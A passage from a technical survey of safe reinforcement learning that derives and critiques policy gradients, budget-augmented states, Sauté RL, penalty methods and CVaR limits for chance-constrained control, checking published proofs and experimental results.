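Let $G(\tau)$ be 1 if every state in the episode is safe and 0 otherwise, so that the safety probability is $\sum_\tau G(\tau)\, p_\theta(\tau)$. Only $p_\theta$ depends on the parameters, and $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, in which the starting distribution and the transition probabilities have zero gradient. What remains is

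$$\nabla_\theta \Pr(\text{safe}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[G \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived this formula through a longer recursion over time steps and believed it was the first explicit gradient for such a constraint. But it is a special case of an older result. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* derives a more general version from an identity that Glynn published in 1990. In their 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues call the estimate SPG-REINFORCE, after REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, which also weights actions by the outcome of a sampled episode.

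The estimate is zero for every unsafe episode, so it gives no direction for improving a policy that always collides. In the previous section's formula for the violation probability, the episodes within budget contribute nothing instead. Both formulas are correct because the sum of the $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ terms averages to zero, so subtracting a constant from $G$ doesn't change the expected gradient. If we subtract 1, only the unsafe episodes contribute. When 95% of episodes are safe, this makes the mean square of the estimate about 19 times smaller, provided that the size of the sum is unrelated to whether the episode is safe.

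The 2023 paper improves the estimate in another way. For any step $t$, an episode is safe if it has been safe up to $t$ and remains safe afterwards. Chen and colleagues replace the second part, which is 0 or 1 in any one episode, by its probability $q(s_t,a_t)$ given the current state and action:

$$\nabla_\theta \Pr(\text{safe}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}\{s_0,\dots,s_t \in \mathcal{S}\}\; q(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

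A critic can learn $q$, so this form is called SPG-Actor-Critic. It weights each step separately, which the basic gradient for a chance constraint does not. An episode that ends in a collision at step 15 contributes to the gradient through the actions before the collision, and an action that leads towards an obstacle gets a lower weight than one that leads away from it, even if both episodes end safely.

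The critic form has lower variance because it averages over what happens in later steps. Suppose that after a certain action the robot stays safe with probability 0.95. SPG-REINFORCE gives that action a weight of 1 in 95% of episodes and 0 in the rest, a variance of 0.0475. SPG-Actor-Critic always gives it 0.95. In general, the variance of a quantity is the variance of its conditional mean plus the average variance around that mean, and the critic eliminates the second part. This argument applies to each step's term separately and is not enough to determine the variance of their sum, because the terms also vary together. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about the sum of the weights, but they leave out the factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, so they call the conclusion about the gradient "merely an intuition". An inaccurate critic would also bias the estimate.

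### Navigation, landing and Safety Gym

Chen and colleagues combine either gradient with a Lagrange multiplier that penalises failure. When $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a safe episode lowers the multiplier by $0.05\,\eta$ and a failed one raises it by $0.95\,\eta$, so it settles where one episode in twenty fails. They prove that the safety probability, averaged over all the policies produced during training, reaches at least $1 - \varepsilon$ in the limit, though individual policies may fall short. The proof requires each round to find a policy that nearly maximises the Lagrangian, but the experiments take one gradient step per round.

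The first test, in 2022, used a square arena with five circular obstacles. The agent chose its velocity and had 20 steps to reach a goal. The weight on safety was fixed, at values between 0.5 and 14. As expected, larger weights gave safer policies and less reward. Learning was slow, and the hardest setting took 2,000,000 episodes, even though the task had only two position coordinates and the obstacles were known and stationary.

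In 2023 the team adjusted the multiplier automatically in a similar arena, with a target of 95% safety, 250,000 episodes and five runs. Average safety over training approached the target with both gradients, but the gradient with the critic approached it faster and varied less between runs. Learning the critic was easy because the designers had already chosen the relevant input. It computed the chance of staying safe from the distance to the nearest obstacle, using two adjustable parameters. The team also compared the joint constraint with the summed one by training policies with many different fixed weights. At equal safety, the joint version generally earned more reward.

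A simulated lunar lander was a harder test. The target was to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout a landing of up to 1,000 steps in 95% of landings. Over ten runs of 200 test landings each, the lander stayed below the limit in 84.3% of landings without any constraint, 89.0% with the summed constraint, 93.3% with SPG-REINFORCE and 95.3% with SPG-Actor-Critic. Only SPG-Actor-Critic reached the target, and its reward was close to that of the unconstrained lander.

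The Safety Gym results are harder to interpret. On CarGoal1, SPG-Actor-Critic earned a reward of 14.62 with 99.06% safety, compared with 7.85 and 89.38% for a Lagrangian method with an expected-cost constraint. On PointGoal1, SPG-Actor-Critic earned 6.76 with 94.30% safety, compared with 5.63 and 89.39%. The safety percentages are presumably shares of safe steps rather than safe episodes. Ten policies were evaluated five times each, so if each evaluation was one episode, the shares of safe episodes would be multiples of 2%. If they are shares of steps, 99.06% safety means an average of about nine unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode, so the policy could violate the joint constraint in every episode.

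### A humanoid and a drone

A joint constraint normally binds only the finished policy. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Caltech of November 2026, also aims to keep the intermediate policies safe. Let $v$ be the amount by which a policy exceeds its limit, negative if there is room to spare. Each update takes the step $\xi$ that is closest to the one reward alone would favour, subject to

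$$\alpha v + \nabla v \cdot \xi + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert \xi \rVert^2 \le 0,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. A policy within its limit may thus use up only part of its slack in one update, and a policy outside it has to move back. In practice the algorithm computes an ordinary PPO step and replaces it only if it breaks this condition.

The Caltech team proves that over $K$ updates, with confidence at least $1 - K\zeta$, a policy that starts within the limit never exceeds it by more than a margin that depends on the bias of the estimates and on sampling error. If the first policy is unsafe, the excess shrinks to that margin, exponentially fast when the step size is constant. The proof assumes that the constraint's gradient changes smoothly, the steps are small, at every update some step satisfies the condition, and each update uses enough episodes.

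The theorem requires far more episodes than the experiments used. The networks for the humanoid's squatting task have more than 160,000 weights, and training took about 6,000 updates. To be 95% confident that the gradient error stays within 0.1 in every update, the theorem requires roughly 800 million episodes per update, if no component of a one-episode gradient exceeds 1. The whole training run took about 590 million steps. Even that accuracy would not help, because the chosen $\alpha$ of 0.00002 would make the margin at least 250, and the discounted cost of an episode cannot exceed 100. The team acknowledges that the experiments do not meet some of the assumptions and that the proven guarantees are loose compared with the safety achieved in practice.

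The experiments also did not constrain the probability directly. The 0-or-1 signal tended to stall learning, so the team used a smoothed version of the summed constraint, in which the cost also rises near the edge of the safe set. They discounted this cost with $\gamma = 0.99$, which worked better in practice but weakens the link to the joint constraint. By their own formula, the proven limit on the failure probability is then about $30\varepsilon$ for humanoid episodes of 500 steps and about $2{,}300\varepsilon$ for drone episodes of 1,000 steps. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 for the humanoid and 0.05 for the drone, both limits are above 1, so they guarantee nothing about the failure probability.

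The case for the method is therefore empirical. The team trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation to walk without tipping, to squat without lowering its base below 0.4 metres, and to crawl with its base and head below 0.2 metres. Over five seeds, the method violated the limits in far fewer episodes than plain PPO and earned similar rewards. On squatting, it earned more reward than CPO and was safer, and it was safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier while earning about the same reward. PPO with a fixed penalty did as well once the team had found the right penalty weight.

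The policies then ran on the real robots without further training. The humanoid performed its movements, and a small Crazyflie drone flew to changing targets while avoiding obstacles, some of which moved towards it. This shows that the approach can transfer to hardware, but the study reports no failure rate for the real robots, so it does not establish a 5% or 10% limit on their failures.

### A condition for every state

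A controller can also check its risk at each step and correct any action that would raise it too far. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, a different team, do this with a critic $V_c(s)$ that estimates the probability of a future failure from state $s$. An action $a$ is acceptable if

$$A_c(s,a) \le f\big(\varepsilon - V_c(s)\big),$$

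where $A_c$ is the expected change in that risk from taking the action, and $f$ is a concave function with $f(x) \le x$. When the current risk is below $\varepsilon$, the agent has room to explore. When it is above, the agent has to choose an action that brings the risk down. A policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier proposes an action, and a fast optimiser adjusts it until the critics indicate that the condition holds.

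The paper describes this condition as sufficient for safety both during and after training. Since $f(x) \le x$, the condition implies that the expected risk in the next state is at most $\varepsilon$. This is enough if $V_c$ is the exact, undiscounted failure probability of the corrected policy itself. The risk in a safe state then equals the expected risk one step later, so the condition at the first step alone limits the failure probability of the whole episode to $\varepsilon$.

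The claim fails if the critic describes a policy other than the one the agent follows. Suppose the critic still reflects an older, cautious policy that never fails from any safe state. At every step, the corrected agent can choose an action that causes a failure with probability 0.2 and otherwise leads to a safe state. The critic's estimate of the expected risk is 0.2 each time, so the condition with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ always holds. If the agent takes such an action at every step, the probability of a failure within ten steps is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%.

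The published proof does not close this gap. It equates the critic's value with the failure probability, although the critic discounts later failures. For changing policies, the proof relies on a limit on how far each update moves the policy, but its inequalities still allow the estimated risk to rise by as much as $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in one update. This bound is 20 for $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The condition may also be impossible to meet, for example if a gust pushes a drone to a place where every action carries a risk above $\varepsilon$.

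The method did well as a practical safeguard. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it had the lowest cost rate of seven methods on three of four simulated tasks. On a real robot arm picking fruit around a moving obstacle, Chen, Zhao and colleagues counted an average of 0.24 collisions per episode over 50 episodes, against 3.6 for plain PPO, although PPO succeeded more often (86% against 62%). On a humanoid's reaching task, the average was 0.28 collisions, against 1.0. These averages don't show how many episodes had a collision, but if none had more than one, then 24% and 28% of episodes had one, more than the permitted 20%.

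## Why the remaining budget must be part of the state

A chance constraint limits the total cost of an episode, but most policies choose each action based only on the current state. Such policies can miss most of the reward that the constraint allows. Suppose an episode has two steps and a budget of 1. The first step costs 1 with probability 0.5, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can take a reward of 1 at a cost of 1, or decline it. The total cost may exceed 1 in at most 10% of episodes.

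If the state at step two does not record the cost of step one, the policy can only take the reward with a fixed probability $p$. It exceeds the budget when the first step was costly and it takes the reward, which happens in a fraction $0.5p$ of episodes. So $p$ can be at most 0.2, and the average reward is at most 0.2.

A policy that depends on the remaining budget earns three times as much. It always takes the reward if the first step was free, because the total cost is then exactly 1. If the first step was costly, it takes the reward with probability 0.2. It exceeds the budget in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of episodes and earns 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. No policy can earn more, since episodes with a free first step contribute at most 0.5, and the others yield a reward only when they exceed the budget.

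More training would not close this gap, because the first policy lacks the information it needs. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) saw a similar effect in *Sauté RL* when they removed the remaining budget from the inputs of a policy that balanced a simulated double pendulum. The policy left much of its budget unused and did far worse at the task. The removal did little harm on a simpler pendulum, where every episode began in nearly the same position and the budget left at any given time was therefore nearly the same too.

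### A recursion for the violation probability

The ordinary Bellman equation does not hold for the probability of exceeding $d$. But if the first step costs $c$, the total exceeds $d$ exactly when the later costs exceed $d - c$. So let $b$ be the remaining budget, which starts at $d$ and falls by the cost of each step, and let $q_t(s,b)$ be the probability that the episode ends with $b$ below zero, given state $s$ and remaining budget $b$ at step $t$. Then

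$$q_t(s,b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,q_{t+1}(s',\, b - c)\,\big], \qquad q_{\text{end}}(s,b) = \mathbf{1}\{b < 0\},$$

where the average is over the action, the cost and the next state $s'$. Lu and Yi prove a version of this for deterministic policies, and later use it to learn from samples with guarantees.

In the opening example, let $p_0$ be the probability of taking the reward with no budget left. Working backwards gives

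$$q_2(1) = 0, \qquad q_2(0) = p_0, \qquad q_1(1) = 0.5 \cdot q_2(1) + 0.5 \cdot q_2(0) = 0.5\,p_0 .$$

The first value is zero because an agent with a budget of 1 can take the reward and still end at zero. Setting $q_1(1)$ to 0.1 gives $p_0 = 0.2$, as before.

The linear program over visit frequencies also works again once it has a separate frequency for each value of the remaining budget. When the constraint is to stay inside a safe set, a single bit is enough to represent the budget. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) adds a variable that starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 when the agent leaves the set. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) uses the same bit in a linear program.

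In these control papers, the agent minimises an operating cost, such as fuel, instead of maximising a reward, and the constraint concerns only the safe set. In one test, Schmid and colleagues steered a simulated vehicle and required it to stay safe in 60% of runs, although the positions with the lowest operating cost were unsafe. Their policy had an average operating cost of 4,122, compared with 5,822 for a method based on the union bound.

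### Larger tables and rounded budgets

The extra variable makes the problem larger. A one-bit variable at most doubles the number of states. With whole-number costs and a budget of 25, tracking the remaining budget turns each state into 27 states, one for each remaining budget from 0 to 25 and one for "exceeded".

Discounted costs are rarely whole numbers, so a table has to round them. Lu and Yi stop counting costs when all the remaining costs together can add no more than a small allowance, which they subtract from the budget. They divide the rest into equal units, rounding the budget down and each cost up, so that any policy that satisfies the rounded constraint also satisfies the original one. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a discounted budget of 2.5, costs of at most 1 per step, an allowance of 0.1 and units of 0.01, the table covers 691 steps and 242 budget levels, or about 167,000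 entries for each original state.

Rounding up also rules out some acceptable policies. For example, a robot that spends 100 steps in a hazard from step 500 onwards has a discounted cost of about 0.42, but its rounded cost is 1.00, because each of those steps costs less than one unit and is rounded up to a whole one. Smaller units reduce this error but make the table larger.

A neural network needs no table and can take the remaining budget as one more input. If costs are discounted, Sootla and colleagues rescale it at each step,

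$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d,$$

so that the same rule applies at every time. An agent that starts with 2.5 and incurs no cost for 100 steps has a rescaled budget of 6.8, because later costs count for less.

### Non-convexity and the coin toss

A set is convex if averaging any two members gives another member. The policies that meet a chance constraint do not generally form a convex set. In the earlier two-step task, moving only at the first step is safe, and so is moving only at the second. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives the policy that decides each move by a separate coin toss, which breaks the budget in 25% of episodes. A search that improves a policy by small changes may therefore stop at one that is only locally best.

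Tossing a coin once before the episode and following the chosen policy throughout avoids the problem, because the expected reward and violation probability are then exact weighted averages of the two policies' values. Schmid and colleagues prove that mixing two deterministic policies this way is enough for an optimal solution, provided both can use the bit that records past failure.

A similar mixture is possible in the opening example. The policy "take the reward only if the first step was free" earns 0.5 and never exceeds the budget, while "always take it" earns 1 and exceeds the budget in half of the episodes. Randomly choosing the second policy in 20% of episodes and the first in the rest gives a reward of 0.6 and a violation probability of 10%. Without randomising, the agent could earn only 0.5.

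To find the two policies, Schmid and colleagues fix a multiplier $\lambda$ on the violation probability and solve the resulting problem by dynamic programming, which requires a known model. They then adjust $\lambda$ by bisection, which halves the error bound at each step. In the example, the two policies tie at $\lambda = 1$, each with a value of 0.5.

The agent can also toss its coin later, when it chooses an action. In *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) prove that, under continuity conditions, some optimal policy chooses between just two actions in each state, using a coin whose bias depends on the state. They call this a flipping-based policy. Each action can be plotted as a point, with its expected future reward on one axis and its probability of staying safe on the other. Randomising over actions can reach any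 weighted average of these points. Two actions are enough because the best average that meets the safety requirement lies on the edge of the region these averages form, and any point on that edge is a weighted average of at most two of the original points.

Their theorem concerns a slightly different constraint, which requires that from *every* safe state, the agent remain safe for the next $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Because the limit resets in each safe state, the policy does not have to depend on how much risk the agent has already taken, but it also cannot shift unused risk from one situation to another. In the opening example, if the state included the remaining budget, an agent with none left could take the reward with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2, and would earn 0.55.

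For training, Shen and colleagues replace the chance constraint with a stricter limit on expected cost. They prove that a flipping-based policy is again optimal under this limit, and they adapt CPO to learn one. On Safety Gym, this improved the performance of existing algorithms under the same safety limits. A likely reason is that standard policies for continuous actions draw from a bell curve around a single action. A robot facing a pillar may do well to steer left or right, but a bell curve centred between the two mostly steers it into the pillar. If so, the gain comes from a more flexible policy and is little evidence about chance constraints in particular.

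### How hard the exact problem is

Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, studied questions such as whether a research project has a strategy that keeps it within its funding with probability 0.85. Their general problem allows any combination of upper and lower limits on the total cost. They prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete if the process can never return to an earlier state, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. If states can recur, the problem is EXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the length of the input.

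In the hardness results, problem size means the length of the written input. A budget of one million takes only 20 binary digits to write down, but a table of remaining budgets needs a million rows. If the budget is a small whole number, such as a limit of 25 hazard steps, the table is small and the problem is easy despite these results. Coarse rounding can turn many large budgets into small ones, with some loss of accuracy.

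Some related problems are hard even when nothing is random. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires that the running total of costs never exceed the budget, and proves that this problem is NP-complete with one state and two actions. The knapsack problem is a special case in which the agent chooses at each step whether to take an item with a known value and weight, and the budget is the knapsack's capacity.

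Requiring a deterministic policy, which is easier to predict and audit, also makes the problem harder. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even under an expected-cost constraint, although a linear program finds the best randomised one. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives efficient approximations for deterministic policies under expected-cost, almost-sure and anytime constraints. The three open cases it reports settling do not include chance constraints.

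*Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) explains that chance constraints are difficult because the best action in one state depends on how likely the policy is to fail elsewhere. In the opening example, the probability of 0.2 is the 10% allowance divided by the 50% of episodes that reach that point. If another branch already used half of the allowance, the probability would have to fall to 0.1. To avoid this dependence, Ayton and Williams limit the risk along each possible history separately, in a way that guarantees the overall limit. Their planner solved a problem with more than $10^{13}$ states in three minutes, and it typically fell a few percent short of the optimum on problems where they could compare the two.

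### Sauté RL: a penalty for an empty budget

Tolerating no violations avoids this coupling, because the agent then needs to know only whether the next action could take it over budget, now or later. In the opening example, the agent takes the reward exactly when the first step had no cost, and earns 0.5. A policy that ignored the first step would have to decline every time and earn nothing.

Sauté RL, short for "safety augmented", aims for such almost-sure safety. Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state and, once it falls below zero, replace the normal reward at every step with a fixed loss $n$. This changes only the environment, so any standard algorithm can train the policy without a Lagrange multiplier or cost critic.

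If the agent incurs a finite loss $n$ for exceeding the budget, then under mild continuity conditions an optimal policy needs only the state and the remaining budget. Its value approaches the value for an infinite loss as $n$ grows. If the problem with an infinite loss has a solution of finite value, that solution stays within budget with probability 1. This guarantee does not extend to the finite losses used in training. With a one-time loss of 200, for example, an optimal policy would accept a violation risk of up to 0.5% for a gain of 1.

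The experiments used five trained policies per method and tested each on 100 episodes. On the pendulum swing-up task, with a budget of 30, the Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC stayed within budget in every test episode, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods sometimes exceeded it. The paper describes the Sauté policies as safe with probability 1, but 500 episodes without a violation are also compatible with a violation rate of 0.5%. In Safety Gym, a few Sauté episodes went over budget. Most of the others earned as much reward as episodes with Lagrangian TRPO, but a handful of very cautious ones lowered the average.

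Raising the size of the loss, $n$, from 0 to 100 reduced violations on the double pendulum, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 caused new ones, probably because such large numbers made training unstable. The budget is the starting value of an input, so a single policy can serve many budgets. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 respected limits of 40 and 80 better than policies trained only with a budget of 60. The method does not prevent violations during training, and each further constraint adds another input.

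A finite penalty can also enforce a chance constraint, though not precisely. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, subtract $\lambda C$ from the reward of every episode whose cost $C$ exceeds the budget. They prove that an optimal policy then meets the chance constraint if

$$\lambda \ge \frac{R_{\text{free}} - R_{\text{strict}}}{\varepsilon\, d},$$

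where $R_{\text{free}}$ is the best reward with no constraint and $R_{\text{strict}}$ the best reward with no violations. In the opening example this gives (1 − 0.5)/(0.1 × 1) = 5. A violation costs the agent 10 at that price, so it never breaks the budget and earns 0.5.

A lower penalty does not help. Above $\lambda = 0.5$ the agent never breaks the budget, and below it the agent always takes the reward and breaks the budget in half of the episodes. Jiang and colleagues also show that with a flat penalty per violation, the policy is optimal for some tail probability. But the penalty determines that probability, which in this example can only be 0 or 0.5 unless the agent is indifferent. To get a probability of 10%, the designer has to randomise.

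### When failure pays

The optimal policy in the opening example earns 0.5 without any violations. Troublingly, the last 0.1 comes entirely from episodes in which the agent knowingly exceeds its budget. The constraint allows violations in 10% of episodes, and the agent uses this allowance wherever it gains the most reward.

Schmid and colleagues found the same behaviour in their simulations. One policy had to steer a vehicle past a restricted area and stay out of it in 90% of runs. Once the vehicle entered the area, the run had already failed and staying longer made no difference, so the vehicle drove straight through. This lowered the average operating cost to 7,260, compared with 7,580 for a policy that was penalised for every step inside and therefore left as quickly as possible.

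In a fishery model, the policy had to keep the stock above 13 units for 100 steps with probability 0.75. Below that level the fish almost never recover, even if fishing stops. When the stock was already in danger, the optimal policy caught whatever remained. Penalizing each unsafe step did not prevent this collapse. The policy trained with penalties waited until near the end, when few penalties could still accrue, and then fished the stock to collapse. That policy caught 121.69 units on average, while the optimal policy caught 130.13.

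Schmid and colleagues conclude that the standard formulation suits tasks that restart after every episode and in which the constraint no longer matters once broken, a description that fits games better than fisheries. The problem is that the objective gives full credit for whatever the agent gains in an episode that breaks the constraint. When the objective is a reward, a simple correction is to count the reward only if the episode stays within budget, as one of the training rewards for language-model agents did. In the opening example, the agent would then earn nothing by violating the constraint and would have no reason to do it.

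### Counting only successful runs

With an operating cost to minimise, the correction is less simple. If failed runs count as free, the agent has a reason to turn expensive runs into failures. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, published in June 2026, therefore gives each run $\tau$ a weight $a(\tau)$ between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights together with the policy:

$$\min_{\pi,\,a}\; \mathbb{E}\big[a(\tau)\,\ell(\tau)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[a(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}\{\tau \text{ is safe}\}\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon ,$$

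where $\ell$ is the operating cost. The best weights are zero for all unsafe runs and also for safe runs above a certain cost. An expensive run thus drops out whether or not it fails, and the agent gains nothing by making it fail. To apply these weights, the state must include the operating cost so far as well as a record of past failure.

In a one-step example, one action costs nothing and always fails, and the other costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required success rate is 25%, the standard solution picks the failing action in half of the runs. Always taking the second action succeeds in 50% of runs, but it is equally good under the new objective because the weights can leave out half of the successes. Several policies with different success rates may therefore be optimal, so the paper adds a second optimisation that selects the safest.

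In the main experiments, a simulated delivery robot had to reach a target within 15 steps without touching an obstacle, in at least 60% of runs. The operating cost was the sum of the robot's speeds. The table gives average costs over 1,000 runs on four courses. Dynamic programming produced the policies in the "standard" and "new" columns, and SAC learned those in the "new, learned" columns.

| Course | Successful runs: standard | New | New, learned | Failed runs: standard | New | New, learned |
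|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 15.30 | 0.96 | 6.85 | 7.77 |
| Simple with slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 16.30 | 0.68 | 6.75 | 11.67 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 14.45 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 8.26 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 9.31 | 0.73 | 4.10 | 5.28 |

Under the standard objective, failed runs used almost no energy because the robot mostly stayed near its starting point and did not attempt the delivery. Under the new objective, the robot failed while trying risky short cuts, which reduced the energy used in successful runs by 1% to 24%. Averaged over all runs, the new policies used 1% to 27% more energy. Whether they are an improvement depends on whether the operator cares about the energy used in failed deliveries.

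The benefit probably shrinks when the limit is strict. On the course with a slit, successful runs under the new objective had a cost of 14.61 at a success rate of 64% but 16.99 at 96%. Under the standard objective, the cost of successful runs hardly changed with the required success rate, because a stricter limit only reduced the number of runs in which the robot stayed put.

The policies are also hard to learn. On three of the four courses, the learned policies' successful runs had higher costs than the standard solution's, and on the course with a slit, the robot never learned to go through it. Training took between 91 and 132 minutes, while dynamic programming took under two minutes for each value of the multiplier. But dynamic programming needed a grid of 50 × 50 positions and 225 cost levels, or 562,500 states, for a robot with only two coordinates, and the grid grows exponentially with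 the number of coordinates.

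## Conditional value-at-risk: limiting the average of the worst episodes

Unlike a chance constraint, a limit on the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes, gives the agent a reason to stop the cost from rising further once an episode has exceeded its budget.

### An exact definition

CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^{\varepsilon} q_{1-u}\,du .$$

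*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses this form, with returns in place of costs. When the cost distribution is continuous, CVaR is also the expected cost of the episodes at or above the quantile $q_{1-\varepsilon}$, and many papers define it that way. This definition fails when many episodes have the same cost, which is common when the cost is the number of steps spent in hazards.

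Suppose an episode costs 0 with probability 0.90, 20 with probability 0.08 and 100 with probability 0.02, and let $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The 0.95-quantile is 20. The worst 5% of episodes consist of the 2% that cost 100 and another 3% that cost 20, so CVaR is $(0.02 \cdot 100 + 0.03 \cdot 20)/0.05 = 52$. Averaging every episode that costs at least 20 gives 36, because those make up 10% of episodes rather than 5%. Averaging only those that cost more than 20 gives 100, because they make up only 2%.

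The meaning of $\alpha$ also varies between papers. Kim and Oh (2023), in *TRC*, use it for the share of worst episodes, which is $\varepsilon$ here. The follow-up to their method, *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023), uses it for the complement, $1-\varepsilon$. Anyone who confuses the two at $\alpha = 0.05$ averages the worst 95% of episodes instead of the worst 5%.

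### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

The definition is awkward for learning, because the set of worst episodes changes whenever the policy does. In 2000, R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula that avoids this:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big]\Big\}, \qquad (x)^+ = \max(x,0).$$

In the example, the expression equals 72 at $\nu = 0$, 62 at $\nu = 10$, 52 at $\nu = 20$ and 70 at $\nu = 50$. The minimum is at 20, the quantile. Raising $\nu$ by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts $\Pr(C > \nu)/\varepsilon$ times that amount from the second. So the expression falls while more than a share $\varepsilon$ of episodes have a cost above $\nu$, and rises once fewer do.

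For a fixed $\nu$, the expression is an ordinary expectation, which an algorithm can estimate from sampled episodes. A wrong $\nu$ can only make the expression larger than the true conditional value-at-risk, which makes the agent more cautious than the limit requires.

### What a CVaR limit implies

If $\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) \le d$, the chance constraint holds with the same $d$ and $\varepsilon$. CVaR averages the quantiles $q_{1-u}$ for $u$ between 0 and $\varepsilon$, and each is at least $q_{1-\varepsilon}$. Hence $q_{1-\varepsilon} \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) \le d$, and $q_{1-\varepsilon} \le d$ is equivalent to $\Pr(C > d) \le \varepsilon$.

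The converse is false, as the two earlier policies show. One incurs a cost of 26 with probability 0.04, and the other incurs a cost of 1,000 with the same probability. Both satisfy the chance constraint with $d = 25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Their CVaRs are $0.04 \cdot 26/0.05 = 20.8$ and $0.04 \cdot 1{,}000/0.05 = 800$, so only the first satisfies a CVaR limit of 25.

For costs that are never negative, setting $\nu = 0$ in the formula shows that CVaR is at most $\mathbb{E}[C]/\varepsilon$. This places the CVaR limit between two constraints from earlier sections:

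$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le \varepsilon d \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) \le d \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(C > d) \le \varepsilon .$$

The larger the violations, the more reward the agent loses under a CVaR limit compared with a chance constraint. In the two-step task with a budget of 1.95, violations are tiny. The agent can move twice in 4.75% of episodes and once in the others, for an average reward of 1.0475, almost the 1.05 that the chance constraint allows. Violations are larger for the robot with two routes, since its short route has a cost of 50 against a budget of 25. A CVaR limit allows that route in 2.5% of episodes, half as often as a chance constraint does.

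### Coherence

Financial mathematicians call a risk measure *coherent* if it meets four conditions. If one cost is always at least as high as another, its risk must be at least as high too. Adding a fixed amount to a cost must raise its risk by that amount, and doubling a cost must double its risk. The fourth condition, *subadditivity*, is that the risk of two costs together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks.

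Value-at-risk violates the fourth condition. Suppose two robots work independently and each causes damage of 100 with probability 0.04. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the value-at-risk of each is 0. But the probability that at least one causes damage is $1 - 0.96^2 = 7.84\%$, so the value-at-risk of the total is 100. A factory could therefore certify each robot separately as having zero value-at-risk and still have a fleet that fails the same test. The CVaR of each robot is 80 and that of the pair is 103.2, well below the sum of 160.

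The formula implies that CVaR is always subadditive. Let $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ be the values that minimize the formula for the costs $X$ and $Y$. Since $(X+Y-\nu_1-\nu_2)^+ \le (X-\nu_1)^+ + (Y-\nu_2)^+$, using $\nu_1+\nu_2$ in the formula for $X+Y$ gives at most the sum of the two CVaRs, and the minimum, which is the CVaR of $X+Y$, can be no larger.

### Choosing between the two limits

Value-at-risk is the natural choice when failure is a single, fixed event, such as a robot colliding with an obstacle, the example given in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015). CVaR adds nothing here. If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a collision has probability $p \le \varepsilon$, then CVaR is $p/\varepsilon$. Limiting CVaR to 0.5 is therefore the same as limiting the collision probability to $\varepsilon/2$,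 which the designer could state directly as a chance constraint.

CVaR is the better choice when the size of a loss matters, as in Chow and colleagues' example of an investment portfolio. It also changes less abruptly near the limit. In the earlier example, slightly more frequent violations raise the quantile from 0 to 1,000, but they raise CVaR only from 800 to 1,000. But because CVaR accounts for the size of losses, it depends on the most extreme costs, which are rarely sampled. If one episode in 1,000 has a cost of 10,000, such episodes contribute 200 to $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}$, and a batch of 100 episodes will usually contain none.

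### A Lagrangian for both constraints

In a 2017 journal paper, Chow and colleagues gave learning algorithms for both limits. Their agent minimises an expected operating cost $G$ subject to a constraint on a separate cost $C$. They discount $C$ under the CVaR limit but leave it undiscounted under the chance constraint, because in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one.

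For the CVaR limit, they insert the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula into the Lagrangian:

$$L(\theta,\nu,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[G] + \lambda\Big(\nu + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big] - d\Big).$$

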